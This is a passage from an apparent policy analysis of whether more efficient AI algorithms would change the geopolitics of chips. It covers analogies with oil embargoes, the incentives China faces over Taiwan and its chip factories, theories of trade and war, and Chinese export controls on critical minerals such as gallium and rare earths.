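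Epstein (2026) argues in *The price of walking away from Iran* that shale has not freed the United States from the region because a disruption there moves prices everywhere. The country pumps 40 per cent more oil than Saudi Arabia, yet its petrol rose from $2.98 a gallon to over $4 for four months, which contributed to the Republicans' loss in the midterm elections. Kelanic draws the opposite conclusion from the same war, arguing that Iran can keep raising the cost of shipping, the United States cannot stop every attack, and the Navy is wearing out its ships and crews for too little benefit. Kelanic's argument is about what the oil is worth to the United States, while Epstein's is partly about what voters will tolerate, which the Dallas model does not measure.

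Oil was not the only reason for the war with Iran. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Geopolitics of the Persian Gulf and War with Iran* (2026) treats the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme as one part of a wider conflict over the region since 1979. Once a state has bases, allies and enemies in a region, it has more reasons to stay, and a fall in the value of the original resource removes only one of them.

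During the war, the United States also blockaded Iran's oil exports, which was on course to cut Iran's oil revenue to zero by mid-December, according to Naharnet. Shale made the blockade easier by reducing American need for Gulf oil, since an exporter that needs little foreign oil can stop a rival's sales with less harm to itself.

### Where chips differ

Algorithmic efficiency has improved far faster than the efficiency of oil use. The 56 per cent fall in oil used per unit of output, a 2.3-fold efficiency gain, took 46 years. At a threefold gain a year, AI developers make the same improvement in about nine months. But demand for chips has also grown much faster than demand for oil. The compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, whereas world oil use took almost half a century to grow by three quarters.

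An embargo on chips also works differently from an embargo on oil. Japan burned its oil stock, and its choices narrowed every month. A state that can buy no more chips keeps the ones it has, apart from breakdowns, and better algorithms make them more productive. But unlike stored oil, chips become obsolete. Each year, new chips offer about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar as the year before, so after three years a rival can get about 3.4 times the compute for the same money. The embargoed state therefore falls behind its rivals without running out of chips, and it should feel less pressure to act before a deadline than Japan did in 1941. Its government may still decide to act sooner rather than later if it sees its relative position slipping every year.

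Conquest is also less useful for gaining chips than it was for nitrate or oil. Chile could dig nitrate out of the desert after it won, and Japan could repair the oil wells it captured. A captured chip factory would need spare parts and engineers from ASML, American design software, Japanese chemicals and customers willing to send it designs. Most of the suppliers are in countries likely to oppose the conqueror. The costs of invasion and occupation and the risk of foreign retaliation, three of Meierding's deterrents to oil wars, would still apply, and losing foreign companies' cooperation would matter far more than it does for an oilfield. An attacker could still gain by depriving a rival of chips, which does not require a working factory.

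Denial should be easier to enforce for chips than it was for oil. Kelanic's puzzle arises because oil from different sellers is nearly interchangeable, so a state that one supplier refuses can usually buy from another. A state refused advanced AI chips has no such ready alternative. But chips worth billions of dollars fit into a few cargo planes, so they are much easier to smuggle than oil of comparable value.

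The histories of nitrates and rubber suggest that a real substitute, such as a competitive Chinese chip, could quickly make control less valuable, though it would probably take longer to arrive than synthetic rubber did. The United States replaced natural rubber within about three years because it knew the chemistry, had the raw material, and needed rubber no better than it had needed in 1941. China has to develop machines that no company except ASML has made, and the chips it wants to match will have improved by the time it succeeds. Being cut off, or fearing it, pushed states to look for substitutes, as Germany did with ammonia, the United States with rubber, and oil importers after 1973. China's state support for Huawei and other chipmakers is the same kind of response to American controls.

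Like shale oil, new chip factories in Arizona add to domestic supply. The experience of 2026 suggests that they would reduce the damage from a crisis in Taiwan but not fully protect Americans from it. Chip buyers everywhere would bid for the remaining factories' output, and prices in the United States would rise too unless Washington kept American-made chips at home. The Dallas results also suggest that the benefit depends on the scale of domestic production. Shale made the United States a net exporter of oil, and the Arizona factories are far from doing the same for advanced chips.

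## Would less valuable chips make war over Taiwan less likely?

New factories in Arizona and better algorithms could both make the United States less dependent on Taiwan. Whether that would make the island safer is less clear, because chips could affect a Chinese decision to attack in four ways. China might attack to capture Taiwan's factories, or to cut off the chips they send to the United States. It might hold back because it needs Taiwan's chips itself, or because it expects the United States to fight for an island on which American companies depend.

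A rough sum keeps these apart:

net gain from attacking = P + s × K + D − L − q × W

P is everything unrelated to chips, from the prestige of ruling Taiwan to the lives and trade lost in an invasion. K is the value of working chip factories, and s is the chance that China could get them running after a war. D is what China gains when the United States loses its supply, and L is what China loses when its own supply stops. q is the chance that the United States fights, and W is what China would lose by fighting it.

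K, D, L and q could all fall if better algorithms make chips less valuable. A lower K or D makes an attack less attractive, while a lower L or q makes it more attractive.

| How chips bear on the decision | Effect of rising efficiency on the risk of war | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Capture: China wants the factories | Lowers it | China could have made the factories work, and now needs fewer leading-edge chips |
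| Denial: China wants to cut off American supply | Lowers it | China catches up by using chips better, so that the American lead shrinks |
| Dependence: China fears losing its own supply | Raises it | In peacetime China still gets chips from Taiwan that it values |
| Commitment: Washington defends the island partly for its chips | Raises it | Chips weigh in the American decision, and Beijing believes they do |

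If efficiency makes each chip more valuable instead, as chip companies expect, all four effects run the other way.

The effects may also differ greatly in size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would gain 10 from cutting off America's chip supply and lose 500 in a war with the United States. Halving that gain makes an attack less attractive by 5. If Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States will fight drops by one percentage point, an attack becomes more attractive by the same amount.

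### Could China run captured factories?

Scholars disagree about whether conquering an industrial economy is profitable. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) examined occupations of such economies, including Nazi rule in Western Europe and Japan's rule over Korea and Taiwan. Liberman concluded that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal from a modern society, because its people depend on wages and central services and find it hard to resist for long. Stephen Brooks disagreed in *Producing Security* (2005). He argued that multinational companies now spread production over many countries, so an invader captures only part of the process, and that foreign firms have little reason to keep investing in a conquered territory.

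The political scientists Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, apply Brooks's reasoning to Taiwan. They argue that the incentives would favour an invasion if TSMC could make its best chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, because China could then reach the technological frontier by seizing the factories. But the factories cannot run without foreign machines, software and chemicals. Pham and Scholten also cite reports that ASML and TSMC can disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely. They call this network of suppliers a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields, and they think it protects the island better than TSMC could alone.

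In *Deterrence Gap*, a study for the US Army War College, McKinney and Harris (2024) think China might try to seize Taiwan's chip factories anyway. They accept that TSMC depends on a global network today, but think the important question is whether China could build its own network around the captured factories. About a tenth of Taiwan's expert chip workforce had already moved to China, they say, and an occupier could bribe or coerce many of the rest. They also doubt that other countries would keep refusing to deal with the factories once their own industries ran short of chips. They argue that American export controls increase the temptation to take the factories, because the controls stop China from buying or making the best chips, and that the silicon shield has become a "Silicon Magnet".

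Liberman's cases support McKinney and Harris's claims about people more than their claims about machines. An occupier in 1940 could force miners and steelworkers to produce because it also controlled the coal and the ore. It could not have forced a company in an unoccupied country to send spare parts every month, which is roughly what a captured chip factory would need. China might still get years of partial production from the machines, or learn enough from them to speed up its own industry, so the value of capture is low but not zero.

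Some Chinese commentators have publicly discussed seizing TSMC. In May 2022 Chen Wenling, then chief economist of a think tank under China's main planning agency, said that China should take the company if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. According to McKinney and Harris, the government censored the remark. The remark shows that the idea has occurred to people close to officials, but Chen proposed it as a response to sanctions, before the October 2022 chip controls.

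Better algorithms would give China less reason to capture Taiwan's chip factories if they let Chinese developers manage with chips from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. McKinney and Harris treat making chips and seizing the factories as alternatives, so by their reasoning, anything that brings China's needs closer to what it can make should make invasion less attractive. But if the captured factories would produce nothing, as Pham and Scholten believe, the effect can only be small.

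### Threatening to destroy the factories

Just over two years before *Deterrence Gap*, the same two scholars, McKinney and Harris (2021), proposed in *Broken Nest* that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, so that China could not capture them. The invasion would perhaps trigger the destruction automatically. The United States would prepare to evacuate the engineers, and Taiwan would publicise plans to hit China's own chip factories with missiles. McKinney and Harris compared the threat to destroy TSMC to Sweden's threat in the Second World War to wreck the iron ore mines that Germany relied on. Because China weighs war against peace, they also wanted Washington to make peace more tolerable for Beijing by stating clearly that it would not support Taiwanese independence.

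The plan was appealing because it did not require the United States to threaten a great-power war, but it was hard to make credible because Taiwan would have to wreck its most important industry after it had probably already lost. Taiwan's intelligence chief said in October 2022 that there was no plan to disable the factories, because China could not run them anyway. The defence minister said the following year that Taiwan would not let the United States destroy them. *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, a reply to McKinney and Harris in The National Interest, objected that Taiwan's armed forces would need advanced chips for their own missiles during a war, and recommended threatening China with a chip embargo instead.

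The threat could also backfire. It deters a government that wants the factories or depends on their output. But if a government mainly wants to stop chips from reaching the United States, carrying out the threat would help it do so. *Broken Nest* appeared when China could still buy TSMC's most advanced chips and Chinese factories supplied only 6 per cent of the chips the country used, so losing TSMC would have hurt China badly. As the controls tighten and Chinese developers need fewer foreign chips, the threat deters less.

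### Cutting off American supply

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), researchers at two Washington think tanks, argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that denying chips to the United States could be a motive for China to attack Taiwan. Export controls have largely cut China off from Taiwan's best chips, while the American lead in AI depends on them. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable advantage through AI, an attack on Taiwan could both stop the flow of chips and achieve unification. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress that politics would still be the main consideration, and they are unsure that Xi Jinping, China's leader, expects AI to be decisive, since China has focused on applying AI in areas such as robotics.

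In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google head Schmidt and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that if China invaded Taiwan, Western AI developers would be hurt far more than Chinese ones, because they rely on the island's chips while Beijing is paying heavily for a chip industry of its own. They think an invasion could reverse the West's lead and might even make China the only great power.

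Given the number of chips each country already has, so complete a reversal looks slow. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, and if the national shares given earlier apply, the United States had about 14 million of them and China about 2 million. Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. An analysis in the online magazine Domino Theory puts it at roughly 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the CSIS projection described earlier implies nearly a million a year. If war stopped all new supplies to the United States and Huawei kept producing at the higher rate, China would need about 13 years to catch up, even if every Huawei chip matched an H100. If China's total instead doubled every year, it would need almost three years.

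China would gain much sooner from the slowdown in the United States. Computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, so after a year without new chips the United States would have about 30 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had. With algorithms improving threefold a year, its existing chips could do three times as much work by then, but American developers would still be well short of their plans.

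China's losses would offset part of this gain. The blog post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, whose author claims no expertise on China, notes that China also depends on Taiwan for much of its compute, and that in a war the United States would stop legal sales and crack down on smuggling. The United States would keep Intel's factories and TSMC's plant in Arizona. The post concludes that the balance would depend on how quickly each country could raise production. It cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a far more pessimistic one in which world production of processors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

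How efficiency affects this motive depends on who benefits. If algorithms improve equally in the United States and China, the ratio of their effective compute stays the same, and a government worried about its relative position has as much reason as before to attack American supply. The motive weakens if Chinese developers catch up by copying American methods or getting more from each chip. Faster progress in algorithms might also convince Beijing that an American breakthrough was close, which would strengthen the motive. But it would make an attack on chip supply less effective, because American developers could keep improving their models on the chips they already had.

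A government that wanted to hold back American AI would also have less drastic options than an invasion. Hendrycks and his co-writers themselves expect the main AI powers to deter each other by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Domino Theory suggests that hackers might be able to disrupt TSMC's production with less political damage to Beijing than an armed attack would cause. The wish to hold back American AI therefore adds most to the danger of war when Beijing is already close to attacking for other reasons.

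### What China would lose

The original idea of the silicon shield assumed that both China and the rest of the world depended on Taiwan's chips. McKinney and Harris argue that American policy has largely ended China's dependence. The controls of October 2022 cut China off from leading-edge chips, TSMC's business in China fell by half, and Chinese factories can replace most of the simpler chips. In their words, "Soon, nothing will be left to take away." They would have preferred to keep China buying from Taiwan and threaten to cut off that supply, because they think preventing a war matters more than winning a technological race.

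Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) offers a way to tell when dependence restrains a state and when it provokes one. In Copeland's theory of trade expectations, leaders look at the trade they expect in future more than at the trade they have now. In simplified form,

expected value of trade = p × B − (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that trade stays open, B is the benefit of trading, and C is the cost of being cut off after a country has come to rely on its suppliers. Suppose that B is 10 and C is 20. With a 90 per cent chance of continued trade, the expected value is 7, and leaders have good reason to keep the peace. With a 50 per cent chance it is −5, and they may prefer to seize what they need before someone cuts them off. The value is zero when p is two thirds. Copeland tested the theory on great-power crises from the 1790s to the end of the Cold War, and Japan's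 attack in 1941 is one of the clearest cases for it.

More efficient algorithms shrink both B and C, because a country that needs fewer foreign chips gains less from buying them and loses less without them. If both halve, the expected value falls from 7 to 3.5 for the confident state and rises from −5 to −2.5 for the fearful one. Efficiency therefore weakens China's reason to avoid war if it expects to keep buying chips, and its reason to start one if it expects to lose access.

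Chinese leaders have little reason to be confident of future access to the most advanced AI chips. Washington still bans sales of the newest ones, and Nvidia has halted its licensed shipments of older ones. In Copeland's terms, more efficient algorithms should make China less desperate about this trade. But China can still buy ordinary chips for cars, appliances and phones abroad. Better AI algorithms barely reduce its need for those chips, so whatever restraint that trade provides should remain.

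### Evidence that trade prevents wars

*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), the academic study behind Pham and Scholten's essay, tests whether trade in parts and machinery for strategic goods deters conflict more than ordinary trade does. Pham and Scholten examined international crises with qualitative comparative analysis, which records the conditions present in each case and looks for combinations that go with a given outcome, here whether the crisis escalated. They then traced the mechanism through a case study of the chip industry and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington. They conclude that these complex supply chains make conflict less likely on the whole, and that moving production home could have unintended harmful effects on peace.

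This kind of analysis identifies patterns but does not measure how much a given amount of trade lowers the risk of war. Causation is also hard to establish, because companies prefer to build supply chains through countries that already get on well. No past crisis involved a supply chain as concentrated as this one, so conclusions about Taiwan rest mostly on reasoning.

Statistical studies of ordinary trade and conflict have reached different conclusions. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) contrasts three of them. Katherine Barbieri found that, from 1870 to 1938, moderate interdependence could go with fewer military conflicts and high interdependence with more. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that trade significantly reduced conflict once they accounted carefully for the distance between countries. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig studied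 disputes from 1950 to 2000 and found that two countries were less likely to clash if they traded more with each other. But a country that traded more with the rest of the world was more likely to clash with any one partner, presumably because it had other places to buy and sell.

Gallea and Rohner (2021), in *Globalization mitigates the risk of conflict caused by strategic territory*, mapped the strategic importance of every location on earth. They expect important places to see more conflict than others when world trade is less open. Taiwan lies beside some of the busiest shipping lanes, so a general retreat from trade would raise its risk of conflict even if it made no chips. By contrast, *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) uses a formal model to show that removing every trade barrier can be dangerous when power is shifting between two states, because the declining state may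 start a preventive war to protect its position. Its main example of such a war is the trade war between the United States and China.

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) quantifies the trade-off between depending on a rival and risking war with it. In its model, two countries negotiate over a dispute. Each leader knows privately how much a war would hurt their own side, and the one who admits to the greater harm has to make a concession to the other. Both therefore have a reason to understate the harm, and if both understate it too much, the talks fail and war follows. When war would badly hurt both sides, there is more room for a deal and peace is more likely. When one side is much more dependent than the other, it concedes more to keep the peace.

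Applied to actual trade figures, the model implies that China made concessions worth 0.2 per cent of American consumption in the mid-1990s, and that these had disappeared by 2015 as the United States came to rely more on Chinese goods. Higher American tariffs would restore some bargaining power, but they would also reduce the losses from war and so make it more likely. The best American tariff on Chinese goods would be 13 per cent if there were no danger of war, but that danger lowers it to 8 per cent. It returns to 13 per cent only if the chance of settling a dispute peacefully drops below 60 per cent.

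Algorithms that reduced both countries' need for Taiwanese chips would have the same kind of effect as those tariffs. They would slightly reduce what the two economies would lose in a war, and so make war slightly more likely. The effect would be faint because AI chips account for a small part of those losses. Mayer and colleagues also assume that other countries stay neutral and that the two rivals fight each other directly, assumptions that fit a war over Taiwan poorly.

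### Would Washington still defend the island?

The United States has long refused to say whether it would fight for Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. Pham and Scholten argue that if the United States makes enough chips at home to withstand a crisis, it will be less willing to defend Taiwan's factories. Domino Theory likewise describes American efforts to secure chips as weakening the island's protection. Better algorithms could have a similar effect by making the factories seem less essential.

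American interest in Taiwan is much older than the island's chip industry. President Harry Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in June 1950, 37 years before TSMC was founded, and President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in 1996, when the company was still far behind the leading chipmakers. Supporters of the commitment also cite its effect on American allies. A paper from Rice University's Baker Institute (2024) on the consequences of Chinese annexation has a long section on military threats and the possible spread of nuclear weapons in East Asia. These concerns would remain even if nobody needed Taiwanese chips. The war over the Strait of Hormuz also suggests that the United States does not leave a region as soon as it needs less from it.

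Needing Taiwan's chips may not make the United States more willing to fight. A war would probably stop production within days, so an American president who cared only about chips would want to prevent it, or end it quickly on whatever terms kept the factories running. In Mayer and colleagues' model, the more dependent side gives way. If the United States had its own supply, it would have less reason to protect the factories but also less to fear from a confrontation, so it could become more or less willing to fight. Pham and Scholten's argument leaves out the reduced fear of confrontation.

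TSMC's factory in Arizona will reduce American dependence on Taiwan slowly. It opened in late 2024 and began producing 4-nanometre chips, the class that Nvidia uses, in 2025. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote in August 2025 that even these chips would have to go to Taiwan for packaging, and that the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent before 2030. TSMC has since raised its planned investment, which may bring that date forward.

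How quickly the United States can reduce its dependence on Taiwan may depend on packaging. In April 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that about 30 per cent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips would eventually be in Arizona. AI chips take up a much larger share of the world's advanced packaging than of its advanced logic fabrication. The Arizona factories could therefore switch much of their output to AI processors in an emergency, if Americans had somewhere to package them and could still get memory from South Korea. More efficient algorithms would help by letting a limited domestic supply go further.

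### If China matched American models with fewer chips

The four effects conflict most if Chinese developers learn to match the best American models with about one seventh as much compute. Beijing would no longer need to hold back American AI to avoid falling behind. It would also have less to lose if war cut it off from foreign chips, and it might expect Washington to care less about Taiwan.

Which change is largest depends on how much each country already relies on Taiwan's chips. China gets few advanced AI chips legally, so its fear of losing them cannot shrink much. American dependence on Taiwan is close to its highest level, so the gain from disrupting American supply could shrink considerably. Under present conditions, Chinese progress through efficiency probably lowers the part of the risk that comes from AI, unless American resolve depends heavily on chips. The answer would have been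 different in 2021, when China could buy leading-edge chips from Taiwan. Better algorithms would then have weakened a real restraint on China while removing a motive that hardly existed. That situation would return if Washington again allowed China to buy the best American chips and Beijing let companies do so.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out that cutting off Taiwan's chips will hurt the United States less once the Arizona factories can meet more of its needs, so China has an incentive to act before then. Expected gains in algorithmic efficiency would create the same incentive if Chinese leaders thought these gains would soon make American developers less dependent on new chips. But China also has reasons to wait, since its own chip industry should improve and its losses from a war should shrink. Its leaders would have more reason to act early if they feared an imminent American breakthrough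 than if they expected a long contest.

### Politics and the military balance

Most analysts think Beijing's political aims, the military balance and the American commitment matter more than chips to whether there is a war over Taiwan. The Chinese Communist Party has sought control of the island since 1949 and has staked part of its legitimacy on it, but it has been willing to wait. In 1975 Mao Zedong told the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, that Taiwan might return to China in a hundred years, and that he would not want it if the Americans handed it over right away. McKinney and Harris think this patience is running out. Support for unification has fallen in Taiwan, which makes a peaceful settlement less likely, and two surveys of Chinese citizens between 2019 and 2021 found that just over half supported unification by force, up from 7 per cent in a 2013 survey.

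Xi has ordered China's armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. A Chinese analyst told McKinney and Harris that the plan was to win in 14 hours, and that American and Japanese forces would need 24 to respond. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, however, mention corruption scandals in the Chinese military, its lack of recent combat experience and a weak economy. McKinney and Harris expect the United States and its partners to eventually counter many of China's military advantages, which could tempt Beijing to act while it still has them.

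Forecasts of an invasion vary widely. In January 2024, McKinney and Harris judged one likely within ten years, with a probability in the upper part of the 51 to 80 per cent range. In the expert survey they cite, 63 per cent of respondents thought an invasion possible in that time and only 10 per cent thought it likely. The blog post on war timelines cites prediction market odds of 22 per cent for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 per cent before 2030, and calls the first figure a little high. It mainly argues that war could start for reasons unrelated to AI, before leaders in either country see AI as decisive.

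Chips are one of four trends behind McKinney and Harris's estimate, alongside the political dispute over Taiwan's status, China's slowing growth and the military balance. If the risk of war over some period were 20 per cent and chips accounted for a tenth of it, making them worthless to both sides would lower the risk to 18 per cent. That reduction would be worthwhile given the harm a war would do, but it would be too small to detect in either government's behaviour.

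### Blockade and pressure short of invasion

China could also blockade Taiwan, seize one of its outlying islands or inspect ships bound for its ports. China's exercises in August 2022 simulated a blockade. Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy and stores only about two weeks' supply of natural gas, so a blockade could halt the chip factories even if finished chips could still leave by air.

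Denying chips to the United States would then be easier to carry out and to reverse. Beijing could cut off American supply without destroying the factories, and offer to restore it in exchange for concessions. The blog post suggests that Washington might agree to loosen export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology, as part of a settlement. The fewer new chips American developers need each month, the longer the United States could hold out. Algorithms that let developers keep improving their models on existing chips would weaken China's bargaining position, much as a stockpile of chips does.

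China would also gain more from capturing Taiwan's chip industry if Taiwan gave in without much fighting. The factories and engineers would still be there, and ASML and other foreign suppliers would find it harder to decide whether to stop serving them, since many of the suppliers' own customers would want the chips. China could then control most of the world's advanced chip production with its supply network intact, so algorithmic efficiency matters more in this case than in an invasion.

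The deterrents are weaker against a blockade. Pham and Scholten concede that supply chains are best at deterring full-scale war, and say that governments would have to make clear in advance which Chinese actions short of war would trigger retaliation. American intervention is also less certain if Chinese ships are stopping cargo but nobody has fired. If more efficient AI reduced Washington's interest in the chip factories, Beijing would be more likely to test Washington with a blockade than with an invasion.

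## Would more efficient AI reduce competition over critical minerals?

China could put pressure on chip buyers without blockading Taiwan, because it refines most of the minerals they would find hardest to replace. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of several of these minerals, partly in response to American chip controls. More efficient algorithms could ease this competition by reducing the amount of each mineral that AI hardware needs, though this effect is very small for nearly every mineral. The dispute over chips might also give Beijing fewer reasons to restrict supply. That effect is larger but uncertain, because China also uses these controls in disputes unrelated to chips.

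### Six materials

AI processors consist mostly of silicon, which producers smelt from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the earth's crust. The materials that worry governments are used in small parts of the chip, in the equipment around it or in the factory that makes it.

| Material | Use in chips and data centres | Larger uses elsewhere | Main producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power converters, lasers for optical links | Radio equipment, LEDs, defence electronics | China, 99% of raw output |
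| Germanium | Optical fibre, some fast chips | Infrared lenses, solar cells for satellites | China is the largest |
| Rare earths | Magnets in disk drives and fans | Electric cars, wind turbines, missiles | China, over 90% of refining |
| Tungsten | Tiny contacts between transistors and wiring | Cutting tools, drilling, ammunition | China, 79% of mining |
| Copper | Wiring, power cables, transformers | Power grids, vehicles, buildings | Latin America, about 40% of mining; China, half of smelting capacity |
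| Helium | Cooling wafers during manufacture | Medical scanners, rockets, lifting gas | United States, 43%; Qatar, 33% |

Most of the production figures come from the US Geological Survey (USGS), which publishes an annual data sheet on each mineral. Its sheet on gallium, Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026), puts world output at about 900 tonnes in 2025, of which manufacturers in the United States used 19. China's dominance has little to do with geology. Producers recover gallium as a by-product of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all made it until the 2010s. For every mineral with reported reserves, Akimitsu likewise finds that the reserves are the least concentrated by country and refining the most. The exception to Chinese dominance is helium, of which China produces less than 2 per cent, according to Goodin's *Helium and Rare Gases* (2026).

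### How much of the demand comes from AI?

Data centres could need up to a tenth of today's gallium supply by 2030, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, an investment site's summary of the same research, puts data centres' 2030 demand at 2 per cent of 2024 world demand for copper, 3 per cent for rare earths and 11 per cent for gallium. These figures cover all data centres, so AI's own share is smaller.

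The effect of better algorithms on total demand is then easy to work out:

fall in total demand = data centres' share × fraction of their demand saved

If more efficient algorithms halved data centres' mineral needs, world demand would fall from 2024 levels by 1 per cent for copper, 1.5 per cent for rare earths and 5.5 per cent for gallium. Demand for copper, rare earths and battery minerals has been growing by close to 10 per cent a year on average, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), so growth at that pace would offset the saving in rare earths within two months. The saving in copper would be about 256,000 tonnes a year, while the IEA expects annual copper demand to rise by about 7 million tonnes by 2040, mainly because of power grids.

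Chip companies use about a quarter of the world's helium, according to Petroni and Orru, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. If AI's share of that helium matches its 12 per cent share of advanced logic fabrication in 2025, AI uses about 3 per cent of the world's helium, and halving its needs would save about 1.5 per cent. The true figure could be higher because AI chips also need a lot of memory. Saloum (2026), in *Tungsten*, estimates that cutting tools and other wear-resistant parts account for 60 per cent of American tungsten consumption. Chips share the remainder with steels, electrodes, lighting and chemicals.

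Gallium is the clearest case where AI's share of demand is large enough to matter. Germanium could be another, since its largest use in the United States is optical fibre and data centres buy a lot of fibre. However, production statistics are too incomplete to estimate AI's share.

Even for gallium, the saving would do little for a buyer worried about relying on China. A tenth of 2024 output is about 85 tonnes. Halving that would leave 42 tonnes, more than four times the 9 tonnes produced outside China that year. The lost sales would also matter little to Chinese refineries, which already have the capacity to make 700 tonnes more than they do.

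The saving also assumes that developers use better algorithms to buy fewer chips. With a price elasticity of 1.5, a threefold efficiency gain would instead increase chip demand 1.7-fold. Data centres' gallium needs would then rise from 11 to about 19 per cent of 2024 demand, and their copper needs from 2 to 3.4 per cent.

### China's controls since 2023

China has introduced five main sets of mineral controls, each soon after a move by the United States or its allies.

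| Date | Measure | What came before it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | American chip controls; Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States; ban on dual-use sales to its military | Wider American chip controls, one day earlier | General ban suspended to 27 January 2027; military ban in force |
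| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten and other metals | American tariffs | Not covered by the suspensions |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | American tariffs | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, processing technology and foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | American controls on affiliates of listed companies | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

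The October 2025 rules went furthest. For the first time, China claimed authority over products made abroad with its rare earths, much as the United States does with foreign chips made using American technology. Exporters would also have faced case-by-case review if their rare earths would help to make processors of the 14-nanometre class or better, or AI with potential military uses.

Beijing suspended these rules for a year in November 2025, as part of the truce in which Washington suspended its own rule on affiliates. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026 Beijing extended the pause by only two months while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal. A similar extension for gallium, germanium and antimony followed on 24 November. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control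 on strategic metals* (2026) quoted a Chinese researcher who called it a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". With such short deadlines, Beijing can also renew the threat every few weeks. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the April 2025 licensing requirements for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets, have stayed in force throughout the truce.

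The controls have raised prices sharply outside China. Tolcin (2026) reports in *Germanium* that China exported 36.7 tonnes of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023 and 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025. The average European price rose from $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025. According to the IEA's 2026 outlook, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Tungsten prices rose sixfold, though strong demand contributed.

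The effect on quantities was less consistent. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11 to 25 tonnes, even though China banned sales to the United States for most of the year. The metal came through other countries, and some of it was probably Chinese. Imports of germanium metal fell by two thirds, but American buyers imported more germanium dioxide, and total imports of the two fell by only about a quarter. When a ban targets one buyer, other countries can resell to that buyer, as happens with oil embargoes. This may be why the October 2025 rules covered foreign products as well.

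Rare earths caused the worst disruption. The IEA reports that some car factories cut output or closed temporarily after the April 2025 licences took effect. *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) nevertheless estimates that American imports of heavy rare earths rose from 74 tonnes in 2024 to 100 in 2025. A factory with little stock can close because a licence arrives a month late, even if imports rise over the year.

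### What a cut-off would cost

Gallium illustrates Akimitsu's argument that lost supply does more harm than higher prices. In 2022 American manufacturers used about 20 tonnes of gallium, worth roughly $8.5 million at import prices. USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimated that if China stopped all its gallium exports for a year, the American economy would lose $3.1 billion, more than 300 times the value of that gallium.

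To make the estimate, the USGS researchers first used measured elasticities to work out how the market outside China would respond. Gallium would cost over 2.5 times as much, and the amount available would fall by 39.5 per cent. They then reduced the output of the industries that use gallium and traced the losses through a table of purchases among about 400 American industries. Nearly half of the loss fell on chipmakers and the rest on their customers and suppliers.

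Higher prices caused only 6 per cent of the loss, and lost supply caused the rest. A germanium cut-off would cost only $0.4 billion, because producers elsewhere have stocks and spare capacity. A cut-off of both metals would cost $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9 billion.

These sums are small relative to the American economy, with the gallium loss at about 0.013 per cent of output. The model leaves out military harm, but it also overstates the loss by assuming that manufacturers further down the chain cannot redesign their products. In its *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025), USGS later applied a similar method to 84 minerals and weighted each loss by the likelihood of a cut-off. The largest expected loss was nearly $4.5 billion a year. Mining Technology reported that the ten riskiest minerals included gallium, germanium, tungsten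 and several heavy rare earths but not copper, which data centres use in far greater quantities by weight.

The IEA's estimate for the October 2025 rare-earth rules is much larger, with $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk under full enforcement. The IEA adds up the value of all the cars, electronics and weapons that contain the affected materials, whereas USGS calculates how much output would be lost after buyers had adjusted. A car cannot leave the factory without its magnets, but manufacturers would look for other suppliers and build their most profitable models first, so the IEA's figure is best read as the value of production exposed to the rules rather than the likely loss.

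If more efficient AI reduced demand for gallium, buyers' stocks would last longer, but not by much. American gallium users held 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, enough for about 65 days. Data centres may use 11 per cent of the world's gallium by 2030. If they used the same share of American gallium, halving their use would stretch the stock to 69 days.

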